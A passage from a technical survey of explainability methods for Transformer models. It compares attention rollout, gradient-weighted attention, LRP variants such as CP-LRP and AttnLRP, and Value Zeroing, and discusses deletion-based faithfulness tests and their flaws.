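Raw attention in the block nearest the output scored 23.99. Replacing its entries with relevance times gradient lowers the score by about 6 points, and multiplying across all the layers lowers it by only 1 more. Rollout, which multiplies across the layers without the new entries, scored 20.05. Most of the improvement over rollout thus comes from the new entries.

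A method can start from a class score and still produce nearly the same map for different classes. Chefer and colleagues repeated the test with maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one. The two maps can differ only for images the model misclassified. Their own method's score improved from 17.03 to 16.04, but that of ordinary LRP barely changed, from 41.94 to 41.93. In images with two objects, LRP also produced nearly the same map for both.

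### A simpler version for two inputs and decoders

In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf dropped the layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) used in their earlier method. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, they multiply each attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over heads. In a model with only self-attention, where tokens attend to others in the same sequence, they then combine the layers by matrix multiplication, as in rollout.

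For the positive class in the example, the products are 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 0.5 × (−2) = −1. These equal the two words' contributions to the score, though the method then replaces the −1 with 0. They match because the gradient of an attention weight measures how strongly the value vector raises or lowers the class score. The product therefore accounts for the value vectors, which rollout ignores, and unlike norm-based analysis, it measures their effect on one class.

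The simpler version also covers models that combine text and images through co-attention, in which tokens of one kind attend to tokens of the other. It keeps four maps: text to text, image to image, text to image, and image to text. The first two start as identity matrices and the others as zeros, because no token has yet absorbed information from another. Each attention layer then adds to these maps its own weighted map, multiplied by the maps accumulated so far.

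The gradients make the entries of the accumulated self-attention small, so Chefer and colleagues rescale each row to sum to 1 before using it in a co-attention layer. The rescaling is meant to give a token and its context equal weight, which reintroduces rollout's assumption that each contributes one half.

In a model with an encoder and a decoder, the encoder never attends to the decoder, so three maps are enough. In an object detector, the map from decoder to encoder shows which image regions supported each detected object. The method is easy to add to an existing model because it needs only the attention weights and their gradients, whereas LRP needs its own rule for every type of layer. But it still can't show evidence against a class.

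### Holding the attention weights fixed

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) returned to LRP and kept both positive and negative relevance. They first identified two places where gradient×input, which is equivalent to a basic form of LRP, fails to preserve total relevance. In an attention head, a token supplies content and also helps determine the attention weights, and the gradient mixes these two effects. In layer normalization, only about a millionth of the relevance remains with typical settings. This is because scaling the whole input up or down hardly changes the normalized output, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero.

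The method now known as CP-LRP treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization as constants. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and relevance passes only through the value vectors. In practice, one blocks the gradient at these two points and computes gradient×input as usual, which takes a single backward pass.

Ali and colleagues tested the two changes by replacing every word in a text with an "unknown" symbol, restoring the highest-ranked words first, and measuring the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On SST-2, the score was 0.847 for gradient×input, 0.855 with fixed attention weights, 0.907 with a fixed divisor in layer normalization, and 0.908 with both. On IMDb, fixing only the attention weights lowered the score slightly, from 0.920 to 0.911. Most of the benefit came from the change to layer normalization, which rollout ignores.

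DecompX holds the same two quantities fixed. CP-LRP and DecompX can differ in the feed-forward network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions of CP-LRP did not apply LRP's rules there. The usual LRP rule passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, which amounts to multiplying by g(S)/S, the factor in DecompX. With that rule, CP-LRP, which works backward from the class, and DecompX, which works forward from the tokens, should give each token the same class score apart from the bias terms.

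### Passing relevance through the softmax

Holding attention weights fixed leaves out the reason the model attended to one token instead of another. If a word in a question directs attention to the answer but adds little content of its own, CP-LRP gives it little credit. Achtibat and colleagues therefore extended LRP to the queries and keys. Their method, AttnLRP, adds two rules:

- When an attention weight multiplies a value, each receives half the relevance of the product. This prevents the doubling that Chefer and colleagues had to correct by rescaling.
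- At the softmax, the score xᵢ that produced attention weight sᵢ receives xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where Rᵢ is the relevance of that attention weight. This is a linear approximation around the actual input.

The softmax rule leaves some relevance unassigned by design. Even if all its inputs are zero, a softmax over N tokens gives each a weight of 1/N, which can't be attributed to any input. Assigning all the relevance to the inputs can make the scores extremely large. On a question about the 1922 Everest expedition, two earlier methods that did this produced scores of up to 10¹⁵, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

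Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by removing tokens, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most relevant, and measuring the gap between the two curves. A larger gap is better. For Llama 2-7B predicting the next word on Wikipedia, the gap was 10.93 with AttnLRP and 7.85 with CP-LRP.

Achtibat and colleagues also checked how often the highest-ranked token was part of the correct answer to a question. For Mixtral 8x7B, AttnLRP scored 0.96 and CP-LRP 0.50, but for Flan-T5-XL the scores were 0.94 and 0.91. They attribute the large difference in Mixtral to its expert layers, which contain further softmax functions and multiplications, so the difference is not evidence about attention alone.

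### The same function, two explanations

You et al. showed that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define this axiom as requiring that two networks computing the same function for every input receive identical attributions. Under this axiom, an explanation should depend on what a model computes, not on how the calculation is arranged.

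The product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If a network computes it as (2 × 3) × 4, the equal split gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the bracket, so 2, 3 and 4 receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each number in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

Attention without a softmax is also a product of three matrices, so a network can multiply either adjacent pair first. You et al. built both versions with the same weights to recognize handwritten digits. AttnLRP's attributions for the two versions correlated at 0.79, instead of the 1 that the invariance axiom requires, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients satisfied the axiom but correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37, so invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. In an ordinary Transformer, the softmax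 comes between the two multiplications and prevents this reordering, so the experiment doesn't show how much the violation matters there.

Rollout also violates the axiom. If a head's output matrix is zero, its attention weights have no effect on the model's predictions, but rollout still includes them in its average.

You et al. then compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT. On SST, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. AttnLRP probably scored lower because its linear approximation describes small changes around the actual input, whereas removing a word is a large change. Most of the gain from bypassing the softmax came in the middle and later layers.

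On IMDb, however, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When they removed tokens in order of relevance, as Achtibat and colleagues had done, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and CP-LRP on IMDb. The evidence for bypassing the softmax therefore comes mainly from one dataset and one encoder, while the strongest results for AttnLRP come from much larger language models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, still passes relevance through the softmax.

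## Testing whether the explanations are faithful

Looking at a map can't show whether it is faithful. Abnar and Zuidema compared their scores with gradients and blank-out scores, but agreement with another measure is weak evidence of faithfulness if that measure is wrong. Most later tests remove parts of the input in the order a method ranks them and measure how the output changes.

### The tests and their assumptions

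For text, the usual measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let f(x) be the probability of the predicted class on the full text, rₖ the k% of tokens that a method ranks highest, and x∖rₖ the text without them. Ferrando and colleagues compute

comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ (f(x) − f(x∖rₖ))

sufficiency = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ (f(x) − f(rₖ))

where the sums run over the percentages in B = {0, 5, 10, 20, 50} and |B| is the number of percentages. Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the tokens that matter lowers the probability. Sufficiency should be low, because those tokens alone should preserve the prediction.

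Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give conflicting results. Suppose a review contains both "brilliant" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for the model to predict that the review is positive. A method that ranks "brilliant" first and "superb" near the bottom scores well on sufficiency, because keeping only "brilliant" preserves the prediction. It scores badly on comprehensiveness, because deleting "brilliant" still leaves "superb" in the text. Both measures also assume that the model processes the shortened text in the same way as the original, apart from the missing words.

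Deletion and insertion tests are the equivalents for images. In a deletion test, researchers blank out pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest and measure the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. The positive-perturbation test that Chefer and colleagues used is a deletion test that tracks accuracy instead of probability. They also tried masking the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case accuracy should stay high if the map is good.

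Other tests measure plausibility, which is how well a map matches human annotations, such as the outline of an object in a photograph or the passages that readers marked as the reason for a review's rating. If a model recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores badly against the boat's outline. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a map should cover the whole object or only the regions that decide the label.

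### Rollout on BERT and on a vision Transformer

The table gives the results of Ferrando and colleagues for BERT on SST-2.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 |
| Gradient×input | 0.199 | 0.080 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 |

In all six combinations of model and dataset in the main results, rollout had the lowest comprehensiveness and ALTI had the highest. GlobEnc fell between the two and beat integrated gradients only on Yelp reviews, by 0.118 to 0.111. The comparison has no random ranking, so it doesn't show whether rollout does better than chance.

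These figures also weaken the case for judging methods by their agreement with gradients, since close agreement is little guide to how a method will do when tokens are removed. In the GlobEnc paper, the method's scores correlated with gradient×input at 0.77 on SST-2. But a method that reproduced gradient×input perfectly would reach a comprehensiveness of only 0.199 here, far below ALTI's.

Ferrando and colleagues also fine-tuned ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, and checked how closely each method's explanations agreed across them, comparing both the top quarter of tokens and the full rankings. ALTI's explanations agreed more closely than those of the gradient methods. This shows consistency, which is weaker than faithfulness. A method that always highlighted the first few words would be perfectly consistent, and models that make the same predictions may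 reach them in different ways.

Rollout looks much better in the tests on images. Chefer and colleagues used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet for the perturbation tests and 4,276 images with outlined objects for the segmentation tests. Grad-CAM, one of their baselines, was developed for convolutional networks and weights a layer's feature maps by their gradients. Partial LRP, another method, stops at the last attention layer. All figures are percentages.

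| Method | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Negative perturbation (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 | 57.94 |
| Relevance times gradient (Chefer) | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 | 61.95 |

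Rollout scores about three points worse than Chefer and colleagues' method when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, and one point worse when the lowest-ranked are removed first. The gap is wider in segmentation, where methods score higher for covering the whole object. Chefer and colleagues left out attention flow because they found it too slow to run.

Neither paper explains why rollout does so badly on BERT and fairly well on a vision Transformer, so any answer is conjecture. On BERT, rollout overstates the contribution of separators and punctuation, so it may rank them above the words that decide the sentiment. Image patches include no punctuation, although some may absorb attention in a similar way. Objects also usually cover many neighbouring patches, so a roughly correct map will highlight several of them, while the sentiment of a sentence can depend on one word. Finally, the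 tests compared rollout with different methods. The BERT tests used integrated gradients, but the main gradient-based method in the image tests was borrowed from another kind of network.

### An audit of industrial inspection

More recent work suggests that the difference doesn't depend only on whether the input is text or images. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained classifiers to recognize nine defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers. They expected explanations to be more faithful when they are read more directly from the mechanism the model uses. For a vision Transformer, this would favor rollout over Grad-CAM. The table gives deletion scores for one small model, ViT-Tiny, with removed pixels set to zero.

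| Ranking of pixels | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |
| Random | 0.480 |
| Last-layer attention (mean of three training runs) | 0.367 |
| Attention rollout | 0.221 |
| RISE | 0.093 |

Grad-CAM did no better than chance on this model. Rollout did much better, and also beat the last layer's attention, so multiplying through the layers helped. RISE, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, did better still. It applies 4,000 random masks to the image and gives more weight to the masks that leave the predicted class probable. RISE has an advantage in this test because both the method and the test blank out parts of the image. Ferrando and colleagues mention similar evidence that deletion tests on text favor methods that perturb the input.

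Jia and colleagues then repeated the deletion test, blurring pixels instead of setting them to zero. Rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693 even though its maps were unchanged, and a convolutional network with Grad-CAM became the best of the four pairs of model and method, at 0.559. They attribute this to blurring leaving some of a small defect visible, which penalizes a map that concentrates on the defect.

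The ranking also reversed on MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial objects and materials. ViT-Tiny with rollout had the worst deletion score, 0.770, and the same type of convolutional network with Grad-CAM had the best, 0.413. This is weaker evidence against rollout than it seems, because the two scores come from different models, each trained only once. The task was also different, since the models only had to separate good objects from defective ones. A black patch may itself look like a defect, which would keep the probability of "defective" high however well the method ranked the parts of the image. That would fit RISE's poor scores on this dataset, between 0.656 and 0.938.

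On the same photographs, rollout's maps overlapped most with the true defects, scoring 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the three models with Grad-CAM. An inspector comparing the heatmaps with the defects would therefore have preferred rollout and its model, the pair that did worst in the deletion test.

### Rollout in a vision-language model

Large models that answer questions about images offer a harder test, because they write out their reasoning before answering. Yuan, Wang and colleagues compared eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), using six benchmarks of visual reasoning. They kept each response fixed and measured how likely the model was to produce it as they removed or restored input tokens. One version of the test ranked only image tokens, and the other ranked image and text tokens together. The table averages their results over the six benchmarks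 for four of the methods. FlowTracer, a recent relative of attention flow, also treats attention as a network with capacities.

| Method | Image insertion | Image deletion | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| FlowTracer | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| VTRACE | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

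On image insertion, rollout matches AttnLRP on average, and only VTRACE beats rollout on MMMU and MMMU-Pro. On deletion, AttnLRP does better than rollout on all six benchmarks, in both versions of the test. Rollout therefore seems fairly good at finding image regions that help restore a response, but less good at finding those whose removal damages it most. A map that ignores the class being explained may be less of a handicap here than in a classifier, because much of a long description depends on the general content of the image.

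Yuan and colleagues propose VTRACE, which uses value vectors as well as attention weights to score how much each token contributes to each later one. It then adds up all the indirect routes between tokens, including those through the model's written reasoning. Without this last step, its joint insertion score falls from 0.610 to 0.470. Rollout's idea of adding up indirect routes is thus still useful, although rollout follows them from layer to layer and VTRACE follows them from token to token.

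### Value Zeroing and the translation test

Value Zeroing, the method of Mohebbi and colleagues that blanks one token's value vector and reruns the layer, gives token j's contribution to position i as

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(xᵢ without j, xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the layer's output at position i and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Take the parts (2, 2) and (1, −1), which sum to (3, 1), and ignore the rest of the layer. Removing the first part gives a score of 0.55 and removing the second gives 0.11. ALTI gave the second part zero, because its distance from the output is as large as the output's own length, but Value Zeroing registers that its removal changes the result. It has a blind spot of its own, since removing a part that points exactly along the output changes only the output's length, and the cosine ignores length.

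Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, tested Value Zeroing and seven other methods without deleting anything. They reasoned that a good explanation of a translation model should help another model imitate it, so they fed attribution maps from a trained teacher model into the attention layers of an untrained student model. Without the maps, the student had a BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation) of 25.8 when translating German to English. When it multiplied its own attention scores by the maps, it scored 45.8 with either attention or Value Zeroing maps, 37.7 with the best gradient method and 29.1 with the worst.

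This is only indirectly relevant to rollout, because "attention" here is the plain average over layers and heads. The result for attention also depends on the set-up. With a larger teacher, mBART, attention beat the best gradient method only when the student multiplied by the maps. When the student added them, attention left the German-English score slightly below the baseline, while Value Zeroing still raised it by 17 points.

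A more basic problem is that Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed these maps from the reference translation and gave them to the student at test time as well as in training. The maps can therefore leak information about the correct translation, and a high score may reflect how much they leak. The test may also favor maps that resemble attention, since the student receives them in its attention layers. When the researchers trained a separate Transformer to reproduce the maps, the maps it reproduced best also helped students most. These gains came from feeding the maps into the encoder. In the layers that connect the decoder to the source text, the maps rarely helped and often hurt performance.

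### Objections to deletion tests, and some remedies

The main objection to deletion tests is that a sentence with half its words missing, or an image full of black squares, is unlike anything in the training data. A drop in probability may then reflect the strangeness of the input rather than how the model used the original. The reversal under blurring shows that this is a practical problem.

One response is to remove tokens less abruptly. In *Soft* versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, a token's score determines the probability of removing or keeping it, and the test measures how much the model's output distribution changes. But *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that some methods do better on these tests merely because they give higher scores. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.4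 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04. The rankings are identical, but in the sufficiency test the first method keeps 1.5 tokens on average and the second about 1, so the first may look better simply because the model receives more of the text.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, which they choose separately for each text and method so that the average becomes a fixed target π:

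(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. In the example, a target of 0.5 requires α = 1 for the first method and α = 0.5 for the second, which makes their scores identical. Repeating the test for different values of π also shows whether a method finds a few decisive tokens or a broad set of useful ones. On Llama and Mistral models, the gradient-based method that Huang and Chan propose did well on the corrected comprehensiveness test, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

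The correction matters for tests that use the scores as probabilities. It would not change ALTI's or Chefer's results, because every method in those tests removes the same share of the input. It also does not solve the problem of strange inputs, because the test still replaces the vectors of removed tokens with zeros.

Huang and Chan also distinguish between letting the model recompute its attention after the removal and keeping the original attention weights. Keeping the weights should favor methods that treat them as fixed, such as DecompX and CP-LRP, while recomputing them should favor methods that credit a token for directing attention, such as AttnLRP.

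Another remedy is to change the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. It is trained to restore texts in which a mask symbol has replaced any share of the tokens, from none to all. A masked token is therefore a familiar input that stands for missing information. This makes removal tests more credible for models trained this way, but it can't help with BERT or most existing language models. Masking also doesn't solve the problem of redundant words, because the model may still infer a hidden word from its neighbours.

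Most of these comparisons also come from researchers who were introducing their own method. ALTI, Chefer's method and VTRACE each came first in the main tests of the papers that proposed them. The tests may have been fair, but the researchers chose the baselines, datasets and ways of removing tokens, and these choices affect the results. GlobEnc's average drop on SST-2 was 0.307 when Modarressi and colleagues masked tokens for the DecompX paper, and 0.174 when Ferrando and colleagues deleted them, so scores from different papers can't be combined into one ranking. Jia and colleagues and Nourbakhsh and colleagues had less at stake, since they tested attribution methods invented by others.

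### Is a fair division of flow a faithful explanation?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky gave a proof that attention flows are Shapley values, which Metzger and colleagues corrected. The corrected proof applies to a game in which the payoff of a group of tokens is its flow through the attention graph, not the model's prediction.

In the one-layer film-review classifier, the Shapley values for attention flow divide the flow fairly between the words but don't explain the prediction. CLS gives "brilliant" and "dull" an attention weight of 0.5 each, so either word alone carries a flow of 0.5 and both together carry 1. Their Shapley values are therefore 0.5 each. If the payoff is instead the score of the positive class, with the attention weights held fixed, "brilliant" alone gives 2, "dull" alone gives −1 and both together give 1. The Shapley values are then 2 and −1, which also divide the payoff fairly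 and do explain the prediction.

Yuan and colleagues use Shapley values in this second way, with only two players, the image and the text. The payoff D is the drop in the response's log-probability when one or both are masked, and the image's share is ½(D_image + D_both − D_text). This takes three masked runs of the model, whereas exact values for n separate tokens would require a run for every subset, or 2ⁿ in total. Most of those runs would use texts with many tokens missing, so the objection to the deletion tests also applies to Shapley values of the prediction.
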